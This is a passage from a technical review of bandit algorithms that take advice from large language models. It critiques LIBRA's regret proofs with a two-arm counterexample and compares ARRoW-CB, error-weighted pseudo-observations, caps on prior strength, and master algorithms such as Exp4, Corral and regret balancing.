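GLRB always plays the pair it proposes. LIBRA plays a different pair whenever the LLM disagrees with GLRB and the proposed pair's width is above the threshold. LIBRA uses the proposed pair's width to decide whether to consult the LLM, but the reward narrows the estimate for the pair it played.

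Two proofs in the appendix do not account for this difference. The proof of the LLM-effort theorem starts from the fact that the proposed pair's width exceeds w, but then applies the inequality to the pair played. The proof of the improvement theorem needs a bound on the summed widths of the proposed pairs and takes it from the analysis of GLRB, where it holds only because the learner plays every proposal. These errors are in the version Cao and colleagues posted on 17 January 2026, and a later version may correct them.

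### A million rounds without trying A

The example of A and B shows that the gap is more than a flaw in the write-up. Suppose the only feature is a constant equal to 1 and there are no habits to change, so the learner simply chooses between two arms. The ridge setting λ, the noise level σ and the limit on the weights are all 1, and the confidence level is 95%. The width of an arm after n pulls is then

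2 × (1 + √(ln(1 + n) + ln 40)) / √(1 + n),

where 40 is the number of arms divided by the 5% chance of error. The arm's index is its estimated mean plus half this width. Unlike the margin in UCB1, the width doesn't grow while the learner ignores the arm.

Let the threshold w be 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so η can't exceed 1, and w ≥ η holds for any LLM. Now suppose the LLM always names B.

Both arms start with an estimate of 0, a width of 5.84 and an index of 2.92. The width is above 1, so the learner consults the LLM and plays B. B's index then falls below 2.92 and stays there, while A's does not change. From the second round on, GLRB always proposes A, whose width stays above 1, so the learner always plays B.

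| Rounds played | Width of A | Width of B | GLRB's next proposal | LIBRA's next choice | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.84 | 4.37 | A | B | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.84 | 0.77 | A | B | 40 |
| 10,000 | 5.84 | 0.09 | A | B | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.84 | 0.01 | A | B | 400,000 |

After a million rounds, the learner knows B's mean very precisely and has no data on A. The improvement theorem limits regret to about 77,000, but the actual regret is 400,000. The LLM-effort theorem limits advised rounds to about 5,600, but all 1,000,000 rounds are advised. The error in the proof is visible in the summed widths, which are about 20,000 for the arms played and 5.8 million for the arms proposed.

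If every pull returned exactly the arm's average reward, GLRB alone would try B about 88 times in a million rounds and lose about 35 units of reward. LIBRA loses more than 10,000 times as much.

The regret bound is so loose that a short test wouldn't reveal a violation. At 10,000 rounds the bound is about 5,600, while LIBRA's regret is 4,000. LIBRA's regret exceeds the bound after about 22,000 rounds, and the number of LLM calls exceeds its limit much earlier, after about 2,100 rounds.

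The LLM-effort theorem fails even for a perfect advisor. If the LLM always names A, the learner never tries B, so B's index stays at 2.92 while A's falls towards 0.9. GLRB therefore keeps proposing B with a width of 5.84. Regret is zero, but the learner calls the LLM in all one million rounds.

Changing the threshold w doesn't help. Any w below 5.84 produces the same run, and with any higher w the learner never consults the LLM. In this example, setting w in LIBRA amounts to choosing once between always and never following the LLM, but the designer doesn't know they are making that choice.

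### Three ways to repair the rule

The simplest fix is to cap the number of advised rounds at N. After that, the learner plays GLRB's proposals, whose widths then shrink as the proof requires. Data from the advised rounds do no harm, since extra observations only narrow the estimates. Regret is at most F + ηN. The designer can set N without knowing η, because with rewards between 0 and 1 the added loss can't exceed N.

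Another repair is to alternate between the LLM's advice and GLRB's own proposal in the rounds where the proposal's width exceeds w. The argument for the LLM-effort theorem is valid for the rounds in which the learner plays GLRB's proposal, because it then plays what it proposes. For A and B over a million rounds, there can be at most about 5,600 such rounds. The learner follows the LLM in at most one more round than that, so the added loss is at most about 5,600η, or roughly 2,260 for an LLM that always names B.

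The third repair comes from an earlier version of the system. Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh (2024), in *HR-Bandit*, used human experts as advisors, and their learner checked the expert's proposal before following it. It followed the expert only if

- the width of its own proposal was less than ζ times the width of the expert's, where ζ is a setting that expresses trust in the expert, and
- the upper bound of the expert's proposal was above the lower bound of its own.

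LIBRA drops this check and plays whatever the LLM proposes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) also separates querying an expert from following its advice, in a setting where a query does not end the decision process.

Restoring the check to LIBRA closes the gap in the proof. The best possible reward is at most the upper bound of the learner's own proposal, and the advised pair's reward is at least its lower bound. Since the two ranges overlap, the loss from following the advice is at most the sum of their widths. By the first condition, that sum is less than (1 + ζ) times the width of the advised pair. The learner plays this pair, so its width shrinks, and total regret is at most (1 + ζ)F. This guarantee holds for any advice and doesn't require η.

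*HR-Bandit*'s theorems on good advice instead assume that no pair's width reaches ζ times another's. This assumption fails once the learner leaves an arm unplayed for long enough, but because of the check, the robustness guarantee does not depend on it.

The table compares the rules on A and B over a million rounds with w = 1. The cap is 5,642 rounds, the exact limit from the LLM-effort theorem, and ζ is 3, as in the experiments in *HR-Bandit*. The regrets and calls are calculated as if every pull returned exactly the arm's average.

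| Rule | Limit on regret if the LLM always names B | Regret if the LLM always names B | LLM calls if it always names B | Regret if the LLM always names A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLRB alone | 77,000 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| LIBRA as written | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| LIBRA with a cap | 79,000 | 2,260 | 5,642 | 35 |
| LIBRA with its own proposal every second time | 79,000 | 35 | 57 | 35 |
| LIBRA with the check from *HR-Bandit* | 308,000 | 250 | 680 | 35 |

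All three repairs prevent the failure, but none gains anything from a perfect advisor over the whole run. GLRB has to try B about 88 times before B's index falls below A's, and good advice only postpones these trials, however often the LLM names A. Likewise, bad advice does no lasting harm when the learner plays its own proposal every second time, because the 57 pulls of B that the LLM causes replace pulls that GLRB would have made anyway.

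Postponing the trials can help if the run ends before they begin. In a run of 5,000 rounds, a learner with the cap of 5,642 would follow the LLM throughout. It would avoid GLRB's loss of about 26 if the LLM names A, but would lose 2,000 if the LLM names B. This is the same trade-off as on Lattimore's frontier.

The repaired rule, which plays the learner's own proposal every second time, gains little even at the start, because with two arms GLRB uses its own rounds to try whichever arm the LLM rarely picks. The early gain should be larger with many arms. With 100 arms, GLRB alone tries each arm once in about its first 100 rounds, while the repaired rule would play the LLM's choice in half of those rounds.

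A cap is therefore reasonable for a short run with an LLM that the designer has some reason to trust. For a long run, playing the learner's own proposal every second time is safer.

### The blood-pressure study

Cao and colleagues tested LIBRA on data from ACCORD, a clinical trial of patients with type 2 diabetes. They compared two treatments, a beta-blocker (114 records) and a combination of three other blood-pressure drugs (63 records). For each treatment, they fitted a linear regression to predict a patient's blood pressure at the next visit. They used the patients' real features but simulated their responses with these regressions.

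The test's simulated outcomes follow exactly the kind of linear model that GLRB and LIBRA assume. This favours both algorithms, since real patients' responses may not follow such a model.

The LLM was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the threshold was 1, and each run lasted 500 rounds. The reward was 170 minus the simulated blood pressure at the next visit. The paper reports the average reward as a reduction in blood pressure, but this reduction is measured from 170 rather than from the patient's earlier reading, so a rise from 118 to 120 counts as a drop of 50.

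| Algorithm | Average "drop" from 170 (mmHg) | Average pressure at the next visit (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| LIBRA | 51.1 | 118.9 |
| GLRB, which has no LLM | 48.3 | 121.7 |
| LLM alone | 45.8 | 124.2 |
| LinUCB, which can't recommend changes of habit | 44.5 | 125.6 |

Adding the LLM to the bandit thus improves the result by about 2.9 mmHg. The reported spread is 2.45 for GLRB, nearly as large as that improvement, and 0.5 for LIBRA. LIBRA's regret and its number of calls to the LLM both levelled off almost immediately.

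According to Cao and colleagues, the LLM did worse because it didn't account for how much more diet matters than exercise in these data. On average, it recommended raising the diet score by about 0.8 standard deviations and physical activity by about 1.1, whereas LIBRA learned to recommend raising the diet score by about 2.5.

The size of the LLM's changes seems to matter more than their direction. Its average recommendation totals about 1.4 standard deviations, less than half the limit of 3. Under the model for the beta-blocker, this lowers blood pressure by about 2.2 mmHg, compared with 6.5 for the best feasible change. The same mix of diet and exercise at the full 3 standard deviations would lower it by 4.9. In the main experiment, simulated patients made every change in full and large changes carried no penalty, so moderate advice was bound to look poor. Real patients might find it very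 hard to change their diet by 2.5 standard deviations.

LIBRA also had the lowest regret when simulated patients deviated from the recommended habits, either at random or in the most harmful direction. The main test showed the same pattern when repeated with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and regret was lower with the newer models.

None of these runs shows the failure from the A and B example. The paper doesn't report how often each LLM recommended each treatment. If the LLM recommended the beta-blocker to some patients and the combination to others, the learner would have collected data on both, and its widths would have shrunk. An LLM that recommended the same treatment to every patient would have been a much harder test.

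### Why random mistakes hide the failure

Cao and colleagues also ran simulations with an artificial LLM that named the best pair with an adjustable probability q and a random pair otherwise. The main simulation had 10 treatments, 20 changeable features and q = 0.8.

Cao and colleagues varied the threshold and the quality of the LLM. LIBRA behaved much like the LLM alone when the threshold was very low, and like GLRB when it was very high. Thresholds in between gave the lowest regret. Regret fell as the LLM's quality, q, rose. They take these results as evidence of robustness, because regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds at every threshold.

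But an LLM that errs at random eventually names every arm. With 10 treatments and q = 0.8, it names each treatment in at least 2% of the advised rounds. The random changes of habit also spread the data over all the features. The LLM's mistakes therefore give the learner the observations it needs to shrink its widths.

In the example of A and B, even an LLM with q = 0 names A half the time. A's width falls below 1 after 57 pulls, which takes about 114 rounds. From then on, the learner plays A whenever GLRB proposes it, without consulting the LLM. If the LLM names A in a share p of the rounds, reaching 57 pulls takes about 57/p advised rounds. For p = 1%, that is about 5,700 rounds and a loss of about 2,300. The loss grows without bound as p approaches zero.

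Randomness can similarly help follow-the-leader rules. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that when rewards are linear in the features, slight random changes to a worst-case problem are enough to keep such a rule's regret from growing in proportion to T.

The other simulations have the same limitation, because their advisors are also wrong at random, though more often than the one in the main simulation. In a test based on fertility data, Cao and colleagues set q to 0.4, and LIBRA still did best. *HR-Bandit* lowered q to 0.3 and described the result as evidence of safety.

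Real LLMs are likely to make more consistent mistakes. A model that underrates a treatment because of something in its training data tends to underrate it for every similar patient, and asking again may well produce the same answer. In the blood-pressure study, the researchers queried the LLM only once for each patient, so its answer for a given patient did not vary. A better stress test would use a simulated LLM that always names the same inferior arm. In the example of A and B, this test would reveal the problem within a few hundred rounds, because LIBRA would still be calling the LLM every time.

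## Can the learner test the advice and adjust its trust?

A learner can test advice against real rewards only on arms that it keeps trying. Several designs add the LLM's predictions to the learner's records, as a plain warm start does, and then use real rewards to adjust how much those predictions count. ARRoW-CB, from 2019, also picks arms at random occasionally, which exposes bad advice but loses some reward in every run. A 2026 design that tracks the LLM's recent errors makes no such random picks, and it can keep relying on a false prediction forever.

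### Candidate weights in competition

*Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) introduces ARRoW-CB, an algorithm for a learner that starts with labelled cases. Each label gives a reward for every arm, as an LLM's predictions could. The labels may be misleading, for example if they come from an editor whose taste differs from the readers'.

The learner has a list of candidate weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 uses only real rewards, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. Each round has four steps:

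1. With probability ε, the learner picks an arm at random. Otherwise it follows a policy, a rule from features to arms, that it trained with the weight that has the best record so far.
2. It observes the reward and estimates a cost (1 minus the reward) for every arm. For the chosen arm, the estimate is the observed cost divided by the probability of choosing that arm. For the other arms it is 0.
3. For each weight λ, it trains a policy to minimise λ × (estimated cost over the real rounds) + (1 − λ) × (cost over the labelled cases).
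4. It selects the weight whose policies had the lowest estimated cost on the real rounds, scoring each policy only on a round that came after its training.

The division in step 2 lets the learner judge an arm it rarely plays. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the learner otherwise plays B, so it picks A with probability 0.05. A fails one time in ten, and the learner records each failure as a loss of 1/0.05 = 20. The average recorded loss over all rounds is 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.1, which is A's true average loss.

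With a UCB algorithm, this selection would be much harder. Each weight might lead to a different arm, and evaluating that weight would require the arm's reward, so the learner would have to choose between whole learners, one for each weight. Pooling the labels with real rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a version of UCB1 that does this can wait exponentially long before it tries the best arm, as in the hand-worked example with pseudo-observations.

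### How similar the labels must be to reality

The analysis measures similarity by how far each policy falls short of the truly best one. Labels are similar to reality, with scale a and slack D, if for every policy

shortfall according to the labels ≥ a × true shortfall − D.

The paper writes α and Δ for a and D. Labels are most useful when a is large and D is small. For A and B, with true means of 0.9 and 0.5:

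- If the LLM predicts 0.4 and 0, then a = 1 and D = 0. Both predictions are far too low, but the difference between them is right.
- If it predicts 0.6 and 0.5, then a = 0.25 and D = 0. The difference is too small but favours the right arm.
- If it predicts 0.3 and 0.5, B appears to be better by 0.2 although it is worse by 0.4. With a = 1, D has to be 0.6.

This is less restrictive than the bias bound V in MIN-UCB, which would have to be 0.5 in the first case. The designer doesn't need to know a or D, because they appear only in the analysis.

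Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem limits average regret per round to ε, plus √(K/(εT)) for selecting a weight, plus the error of the best weight on the list. With m labelled cases, the labels' bias contributes at most

(1 − λ)mD / (λt + (1 − λ)ma)

to that error after t rounds. When the labels match reality, D is 0, and each labelled case can be worth K/ε real rounds, or 20 for two arms and ε = 0.1. When they are badly wrong, the weight λ = 1 removes their influence, however many there are.

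ARRoW-CB is therefore guaranteed the same regret rate, T^(2/3), as its baseline, a learner that explores by picking at random and ignores the labels. This rate requires an ε of order T^(−1/3). The paper gives T^(−2/3), which appears to be a slip, since with that value the bound would grow like T^(5/6).

The theorem's constants are also large. With two arms, eight weights, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the term for selecting a weight stays above 1 per round for about the first 410,000 rounds. No learner can lose more than 1 per round, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for shorter runs.

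### What the random picks cost

The random picks lower the reward even when the advice is perfect, because half of them go to B. Making fewer random picks reduces this loss but delays the discovery that the advice is wrong. The table assumes that the learner follows the advice until it has tried the other arm ten times at random, and that ten trials are enough to expose an error. The experiments used the same three values of ε.

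| ε | Loss over 10,000 rounds if the advice is A | Average rounds to ten random trials of A if the advice is B | Loss over 10,000 rounds if the advice is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 25 | 1,600 | about 660 |
| 0.0625 | 125 | 320 | about 245 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 200 | about 270 |

UCB1 without advice loses 46. Only the smallest ε loses less than that when the advice is right, and it loses the most when the advice is wrong. Still, all three losses from wrong advice are far below the 4,000 that a learner would lose by always following the advice, and they don't depend on how many labels support the advice.

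### The test on 524 datasets

Zhang and colleagues turned 524 classification datasets into bandit problems, with one arm per class and a reward for choosing the right class. They gave the learner labels for 0.5% to 4% of each dataset at the start, and corrupted these labels in various ways and to various degrees.

The harshest condition moved every label to the next class on the list. The learner that ignored the labels then did best, and ARRoW-CB did slightly worse because it had to learn that the labels were useless. The difference shrank when ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1. If "no worse" means no worse on every problem, ARRoW-CB therefore narrowly fails that standard in its own experiments.

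With correct labels, the best learner trusted them completely and never explored, and ARRoW-CB came second. When the researchers changed only a quarter of the labels, ARRoW-CB did better than every alternative, including a version of it limited to the weights 0 and 1. ARRoW-CB was the only method that was best or close to best in every condition.

Two features of the test probably make these results look better than they would be in practice. The researchers chose the learning rate that had worked best for each algorithm in each dataset and setting, whereas a deployed learner gets only one attempt. The test also had at least 2.9 real rounds for every label, and an LLM could supply far more labels per round.

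### Weighting predictions by recent error

*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (April 2026) consults the LLM throughout the run. Before each pull, the LLM predicts the reward of the arm that LinUCB has chosen. After the pull, it predicts what the other arms would have paid, and LinUCB records these predictions as fractions of an observation. Each fraction is

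w = w₀ × e^(−gE),

where w₀ is a base weight, g sets how strictly the formula punishes errors, and E is a running average of the squared error on the arms played. After each round, E becomes 0.95 times its old value plus 0.05 times the latest squared error. The experiment set w₀ to 0.3 and g to 10.

This average starts at 0, so the LLM has the most influence before its advice has been tested. If the errors are steady, E takes about 14 rounds to get halfway to their true level.

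The formula also lowers an LLM's weight when rewards are unpredictable, even if its predictions are correct. An LLM that correctly predicts 0.5 for B still has a squared error of 0.25, because each reward is 0 or 1, and its weight falls to 0.02. An LLM that wrongly predicts 0.7 for A has an average squared error of only 0.13 and gets a weight of 0.08.

### Prompt wording and a doubtful explanation

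The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in single runs of 100 rounds. In one task, the learner picked one of five articles for a reader from Microsoft's MIND news dataset. The other task used data on mushrooms, with a reward of −35 for eating a poisonous one and 5 for eating an edible one.

| Task | Method | Regret after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| News | LinUCB alone | 32 |
| News | Generic prompt, fixed weight of 0.1 | 35 |
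| News | Specific prompt, fixed weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| News | Specific prompt, weight set by recent error | 33 |
| Mushrooms | LinUCB alone | 265 |
| Mushrooms | Generic prompt, fixed weight of 0.1 | 295 |
| Mushrooms | Generic prompt with feature descriptions, fixed weight of 0.1 | 365 |

The generic prompt asked what reward an arm would have produced, while the specific one asked how likely the reader was to click on each article. The result was worse than the baseline with the generic prompt and better than the baseline with the specific one. The paper concludes that the prompt's wording matters more than the formula for the weight.

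That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. About 38% of rounds in the news task included an article that the reader clicked, so random choices would have lost about 30 clicks. LinUCB alone lost 32, so it had learned almost nothing by the end of the run. The improvement from 32 to 26 is six extra clicks, which could be partly luck.

The paper reports that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives an error-based weight w between 0.13 and 0.18. The LLM would then have had more influence than under the fixed weight of 0.1. This seems to conflict with the paper's explanation for the error-based weight's poor result, which is that the formula pushed w below 0.02 and so removed nearly all of a useful LLM's influence. Because the two methods differ in base weight as well as in the formula, the comparison doesn't show what the formula contributed.

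A low E is also weak evidence that the LLM had any information about the readers. If readers click on 7% of the articles shown, an LLM that predicts 7% for every article has a squared error of about 0.065, in the middle of the reported range.

The researchers didn't try the error-based weight on the mushroom task, where using the LLM hurt performance. It would probably have helped, because the rewards are so large that a single error of 40 would keep w close to zero for the rest of the run. g therefore has to be set to suit the scale of the rewards.

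### Errors on arms the learner doesn't play

E measures errors only on the arms that the learner plays, but w controls predictions about the arms it doesn't play. An LLM can be right about the played arms and wrong about the others.

Suppose arm B gives a reward of exactly 0.5 every time and arm A gives 0.9, but the LLM predicts 0.5 for B and 0.3 for A. The settings are those of the experiment, including an exploration parameter of 1 for LinUCB, and the only feature is a constant. Both arms start with an index of 1, and we assume the tie goes to B.

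LinUCB alone would try A in the second round, because A's index is still 1 and B's has fallen to 0.957. With the LLM, the learner has also recorded 0.3 of an observation of A, with a value of 0.3, which lowers A's index to 0.946. The learner therefore plays B again, and does so in every later round as the false observations of A accumulate and A's index falls towards 0.3.

The learner never tries A, and it loses 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. LinUCB alone would lose about 1. E stays at exactly zero, so w stays at its maximum. If the learner had tried A even once, it would have observed the LLM's error and begun to correct it. ARRoW-CB would have tried A at random.

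No theorem rules out this failure. The paper informally analyzes how a biased prediction shifts an estimate and concludes that the best weight is inversely proportional to the LLM's average squared error, but it doesn't derive a regret bound. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that few papers on LLM-assisted bandits offer strong regret guarantees, and that those guarantees need strong assumptions.

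The paper also suggests reducing the weight over time and argues that LinUCB's usual guarantee then holds in the long run, but whether it does depends on the total weight. One proposed schedule is w₀τ/(t + τ), where τ sets how fast the weight falls. With this schedule, the pseudo-observations of an unplayed arm add up to about w₀τ ln T. A UCB algorithm returns to an arm that looks bad only about ln T times, so false observations can keep growing in proportion to real ones. Another proposed schedule, w₀e^(−t/τ), keeps the total to at most about w₀τ, which is 10 for w₀ = 0.1 and τ = 100.

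### Letting data set the trust when every case is informative

Advice is easier to test when the evidence doesn't depend on it. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) studies this case in ordinary regression, where every data point informs the estimate whatever the LLM predicted. Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how strongly each feature affects an outcome, and used the answers as the centre of a prior.

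The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable, so the researchers used the data to set the strength of the prior. The prior weakens as the estimates made after seeing the data move away from the LLM's answers, with its strength inversely proportional to the squared distance between them. This cut the harm from a wrong centre to about a quarter when measured against a weak standard prior centred on zero, and left no harm when measured against a wider prior.

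On 18 further problems, the LLM's answers helped on six and hurt on four. A rule that either accepted or rejected the LLM's prior accepted a harmful one. A weighted mixture of priors was safer, with a relative regret of at most 7.5% on every problem. Zou and Liu also guarantee that the adjusted prior does no worse than using no prior when there are at least five coefficients and the features are uncorrelated, but a weak standard prior can still do better than the adjusted one.

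Asking the LLM again was not a useful test of its advice, because its errors were so similar across answers that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one.

### A cap on the strength of the advice

A simpler safeguard is to cap the number of pseudo-observations the advice can count for. If N pseudo-observations put an arm's mean lower than a known rival's by h, UCB1 first tries that arm after about e^(Nh²/2) rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, h can't exceed 1, so a cap of 10 limits the delay to about 150 rounds however bad the advice is. A cap of 100 allows a delay of up to e^50 rounds, which is too long to be a useful limit.

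*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* also supports a cap, by giving a lower bound on the loss from a confidently wrong prior. The bound applies to learners that never favour an arm they consider less likely to be best. In the paper's example, the prior gives 80% probability to the wrong one of eight doses. If doses differ in success rate by 0.2, the learner must give about 30 wrong doses on average before it can identify the best one with 99% confidence. The same formula gives about 40 wrong doses for a prior of 99% and about 68 for a prior of 99.9999%. This number grows with the logarithm of the prior's odds. Each pseudo-observation multiplies those odds by a roughly constant factor, so the number of wrong doses grows roughly in proportion to the number of pseudo-observations.

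*ParetoBandit* (April 2026), the request router, has such a cap. In the earlier test with the best and worst models' scores swapped, a cap of 10 kept median regret at 78, the same as without any prior, while higher caps raised it. The paper therefore recommends 10 when the quality of the prior is unknown. Its default, 1,164, is based on the assumption that the prior is right.

The test also included priors that were incomplete instead of reversed. One came only from school mathematics problems, on which all three models did well, so it gave little information about which was best. It still reduced median regret to between 61 and 67. Regret varied much less between runs when the algorithm had a prior, even a reversed one. Some of this reduction in variation may be due to the exploration setting, which was 0.01 with a prior and 0.05 without.

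The figure of 78 for the reversed prior is less reassuring than it looks. The paper's average scores imply that a router would lose about 73 over the 1,824 requests if it always used the second-best model, and about 57 if it always used the best. The learner without a prior therefore did worse than it would have by always using the second-best model. The router with the reversed prior could have matched that learner by quickly abandoning the worst model, without ever discovering the best one.

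A cap of 10 gives no protection on A and B with the same settings. The router widens the margin of an arm that it hasn't played for a while, but only up to a factor of about 14. If the advice puts A at 0.3 with 10 pseudo-observations, and the only feature is a constant, A's index never exceeds

0.3 + 0.01 × √(200/11) ≈ 0.34.

B yields a reward of 0.5, so the router never tries A. The system gives old data less weight over time, but A's estimate stays at 0.3 until a real reward from A arrives. The cap protects UCB1 because UCB1's margin is wide and keeps growing. A designer who relies on a cap has to choose it together with the exploration setting.

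### When to consult an LLM at all

Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, offer a check that comes before any question of trust. They compare bandits that query an LLM in every round with ordinary bandits that read text through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Their rule has two steps:

1. Ask whether the reward depends on a judgement about the text that similarity of meaning can't capture. If so, an LLM is likely to help. If the reward depends only on numbers or structure, an ordinary bandit is enough.
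2. If the answer is unclear, run LinUCB with embeddings of different lengths. If its accuracy levels off near the LLM's with short or medium embeddings, the LLM isn't worth its cost.

The evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small, older models. On Banking77, where the learner sorts bank customers' complaints into 77 types, ordinary bandits with embeddings matched or beat the LLMs at much lower cost. In simulated film recommendation, when the reward depended on the text, the best method used an LLM. A version that predicted all arms' rewards together had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB. But a version that predicted each arm's reward separately had a regret of 17.2, so the first step of the rule doesn't guarantee a gain.

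An LLM that chose films without seeing any past rewards sometimes did worse than random choice. When another LLM prompt set the rewards, the LLM choosing films had a regret of 181, compared with 130 for random choice. Its regret fell to 36 when it received feedback from earlier rounds.

The paper's new methods also explore in a way that Zou and Liu's findings call into question. They query the LLM several times with the same question and use the spread of its answers as the margin for exploration. If every answer for A is 0.3, the spread is zero, and the learner has no reason to try A.

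The second step of the rule requires measuring the LLM's accuracy on past cases, which a new service doesn't have. It also compares accuracy after learning, whereas a warm start is meant to help before the learner has data. An LLM could fail this check and still prevent some early losses.

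## What does it cost to run an advised and an unadvised learner side by side?

The designs so far put the LLM's advice inside a single learner. A designer can instead run two learners, one that uses the LLM and one that ignores it, and add a master algorithm that decides which one picks the arm in each round. The master learns from the rewards which learner to favour. It needs no bias bound and no information about how the advice works.

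Running both learners adds regret because the master must use the worse learner for some rounds to find out which one is worse. In the example of A and B, useless advice can raise regret over 10,000 rounds from about 40 to several hundred.

### Experts that don't learn

The problem is easiest when the candidates are fixed rules. An LLM that assigns each type of customer to an arm, and never changes its mind, is such a rule. Exp4, from a 2002 paper by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire, handles a list of these "experts" as follows:

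1. Each expert recommends an arm, and the algorithm draws an arm at random, in proportion to the weights of the experts behind it.
2. It observes the loss (1 minus the reward) and estimates every arm's loss from it, as ARRoW-CB does.
3. It charges each expert the estimated loss of the arm that expert recommended, and lowers the expert's weight exponentially in its total charge.

*The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) gives the algorithm's regret against the best of N experts as order √(KT ln N), for K arms and T rounds. With two experts, two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 118, ignoring constants. The bound grows so slowly with N that a designer could include hundreds of fixed rules as experts.

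UCB1's recommendations depend on the data it has received, and it receives less data under a master. Exp4's guarantee compares the master with each expert's actual performance during the run, but the designer wants a comparison with UCB1 running alone.

Suppose there are ten arms. Arm A has an average reward of 0.9, the arm the LLM recommends has 0.8, and the other eight have 0.5. UCB1 has to explore all ten, so its average reward stays below 0.8 for roughly its first 2,400 rounds. In response, a master algorithm may switch to the LLM and let UCB1 act in only one round in 100. UCB1 then needs about 240,000 total rounds to overtake the LLM.

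*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) shows that, without further assumptions, two learners can be built so that every master's regret grows in proportion to T, even though one of them has constant regret when it runs alone. For example, suppose one learner pulls the better arm, A, as long as it acts in every round, but switches to B for good once it misses a turn. The other always pulls B. A master that doesn't know which is which starts with the wrong one half the time, and after that neither learner will ever pull A. Its average loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 2,000.

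### Corral: never let a learner's share fall too fast

Agarwal and colleagues therefore require each learner to be stable, meaning its regret must not grow too much when it acts only occasionally. Let p be the probability that the master picks a given learner, and let ρ be the largest value of 1/p during the run. A learner with regret R is stable with exponent α if its regret under the master is at most ρ^α × R on average.

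The stability exponent is typically 1/2. Suppose a learner's regret grows like √T and it acts in one round in 25. It gets T/25 observations, so its regret over those rounds is about √T/5. Scaled up by 25 to cover the whole run, this becomes 5√T, which is larger than √T by a factor of 25^(1/2). Agarwal and colleagues prove stability with this exponent for Exp4 and Thompson sampling, and *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) proves it for UCB1.

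Their master, Corral, picks a learner at random according to its current probabilities, plays that learner's arm and observes the loss. It passes the loss divided by p to that learner, and a loss of 0 to the others. It then updates every probability by

new 1/p = old 1/p + η × (estimated loss − λ),

where η is the learning rate and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Corral's update lowers a learner's share of the rounds much more gently than exponential weights do. Suppose there are two learners, η = 0.014, and one learner's estimated total loss is 500 higher than the other's. The learner with the higher loss would act in about one round in 1,200 under exponential weights, but about one in 8 under Corral's update. If the difference doubles to 1,000, the figures become one in 1.4 million and one in 15.

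Whenever a learner's probability reaches a new low, Corral also raises that learner's own η, by about 11% each time in a run of 10,000 rounds. This lets a learner that improves after a bad start regain its share quickly.

For a learner with exponent 1/2 and regret bound R, Corral's total regret is at most of order

M/η + Tη + ηR²,

where M is the number of learners. The best η depends on R, so the designer has to decide which learner the guarantee should favour. Take M = 2, T = 10,000 and the worst-case bound of 430 for UCB1, and leave out constants and logarithms. If the designer tunes η for UCB1, the limit is about 1,250 when the advice is useless and 660 when it is perfect. If the designer tunes η for a perfect advisor, the limits are about 2,900 and 280. UCB1 alone loses about 38 on A and B by the equation of Han and colleagues, so Corral's guarantee doesn't show a gain here even when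 the LLM is always right.

In one application, which is close to the case of an LLM that supplies a prior, Corral runs several copies of Thompson sampling, each with a different prior, one of which must be the true one. The guarantee holds on average over problems drawn from the true prior. If that prior gives A a 95% chance of being best, Thompson sampling's bound with two arms is about 63 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 118 for an even prior. But the master adds √(MTK) to the bound, which is 200 for M = 2 copies, T = 10,000 rounds and K = 2 arms. This is more than the reduction of 55 from the sharper prior.

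The stability requirement was inconvenient in practice because the designer had to check it for each learner. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) removed the requirement with a wrapper that works for almost any learner built for fixed reward distributions. Each time the master picks a learner, that learner acts twice. It first acts normally and learns from the reward. It then repeats a rule chosen at random from those it has used so far, and only this second reward goes to the master. The average quality of these repeats doesn't drop suddenly when the learner tries something new, so the master gets a steadier signal.

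### Regret balancing: hold each learner to its claim

Other masters use a direct test instead of random weights. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, estimate each learner's loss so far and always pick the learner with the smallest estimate. A learner can have a small loss because it acts well or because it has hardly acted, so the rule both exploits and explores. The method requires a bound on the best learner's regret, and total regret is then at most M times the largest value of that bound.

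Later that year, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, let every learner come with its own claim, which may be false. The claim is a limit on what the learner loses in n rounds of its own. The master

1. picks the learner whose claimed loss so far is smallest,
2. plays its arm and gives it the reward,
3. drops any learner whose claim contradicts another learner's rewards.

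The test in the last step rests on two limits on the best possible average reward. If learner i's claim is true, that reward is at most

i's average reward + (i's claimed loss)/n + margin,

where n is the number of rounds in which i has acted. Whatever anyone claims, it is also at least the average reward of any other learner minus that learner's margin. If the first figure falls below the second, i's claim must be false. The margins are c√(ln(M ln n/δ)/n), where δ is the accepted chance of error and c a constant. With high probability, the master never drops a learner whose claim is true.

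### The cost for A and B

Suppose the advised learner always pulls the arm the LLM names, and its claimed bound on losses over n rounds is √n. The unadvised learner is UCB1, with a claimed bound of 4√n, which is close to the algorithm's worst-case bound. Let c = 1 and δ = 5%, and suppose every pull returns exactly the arm's average.

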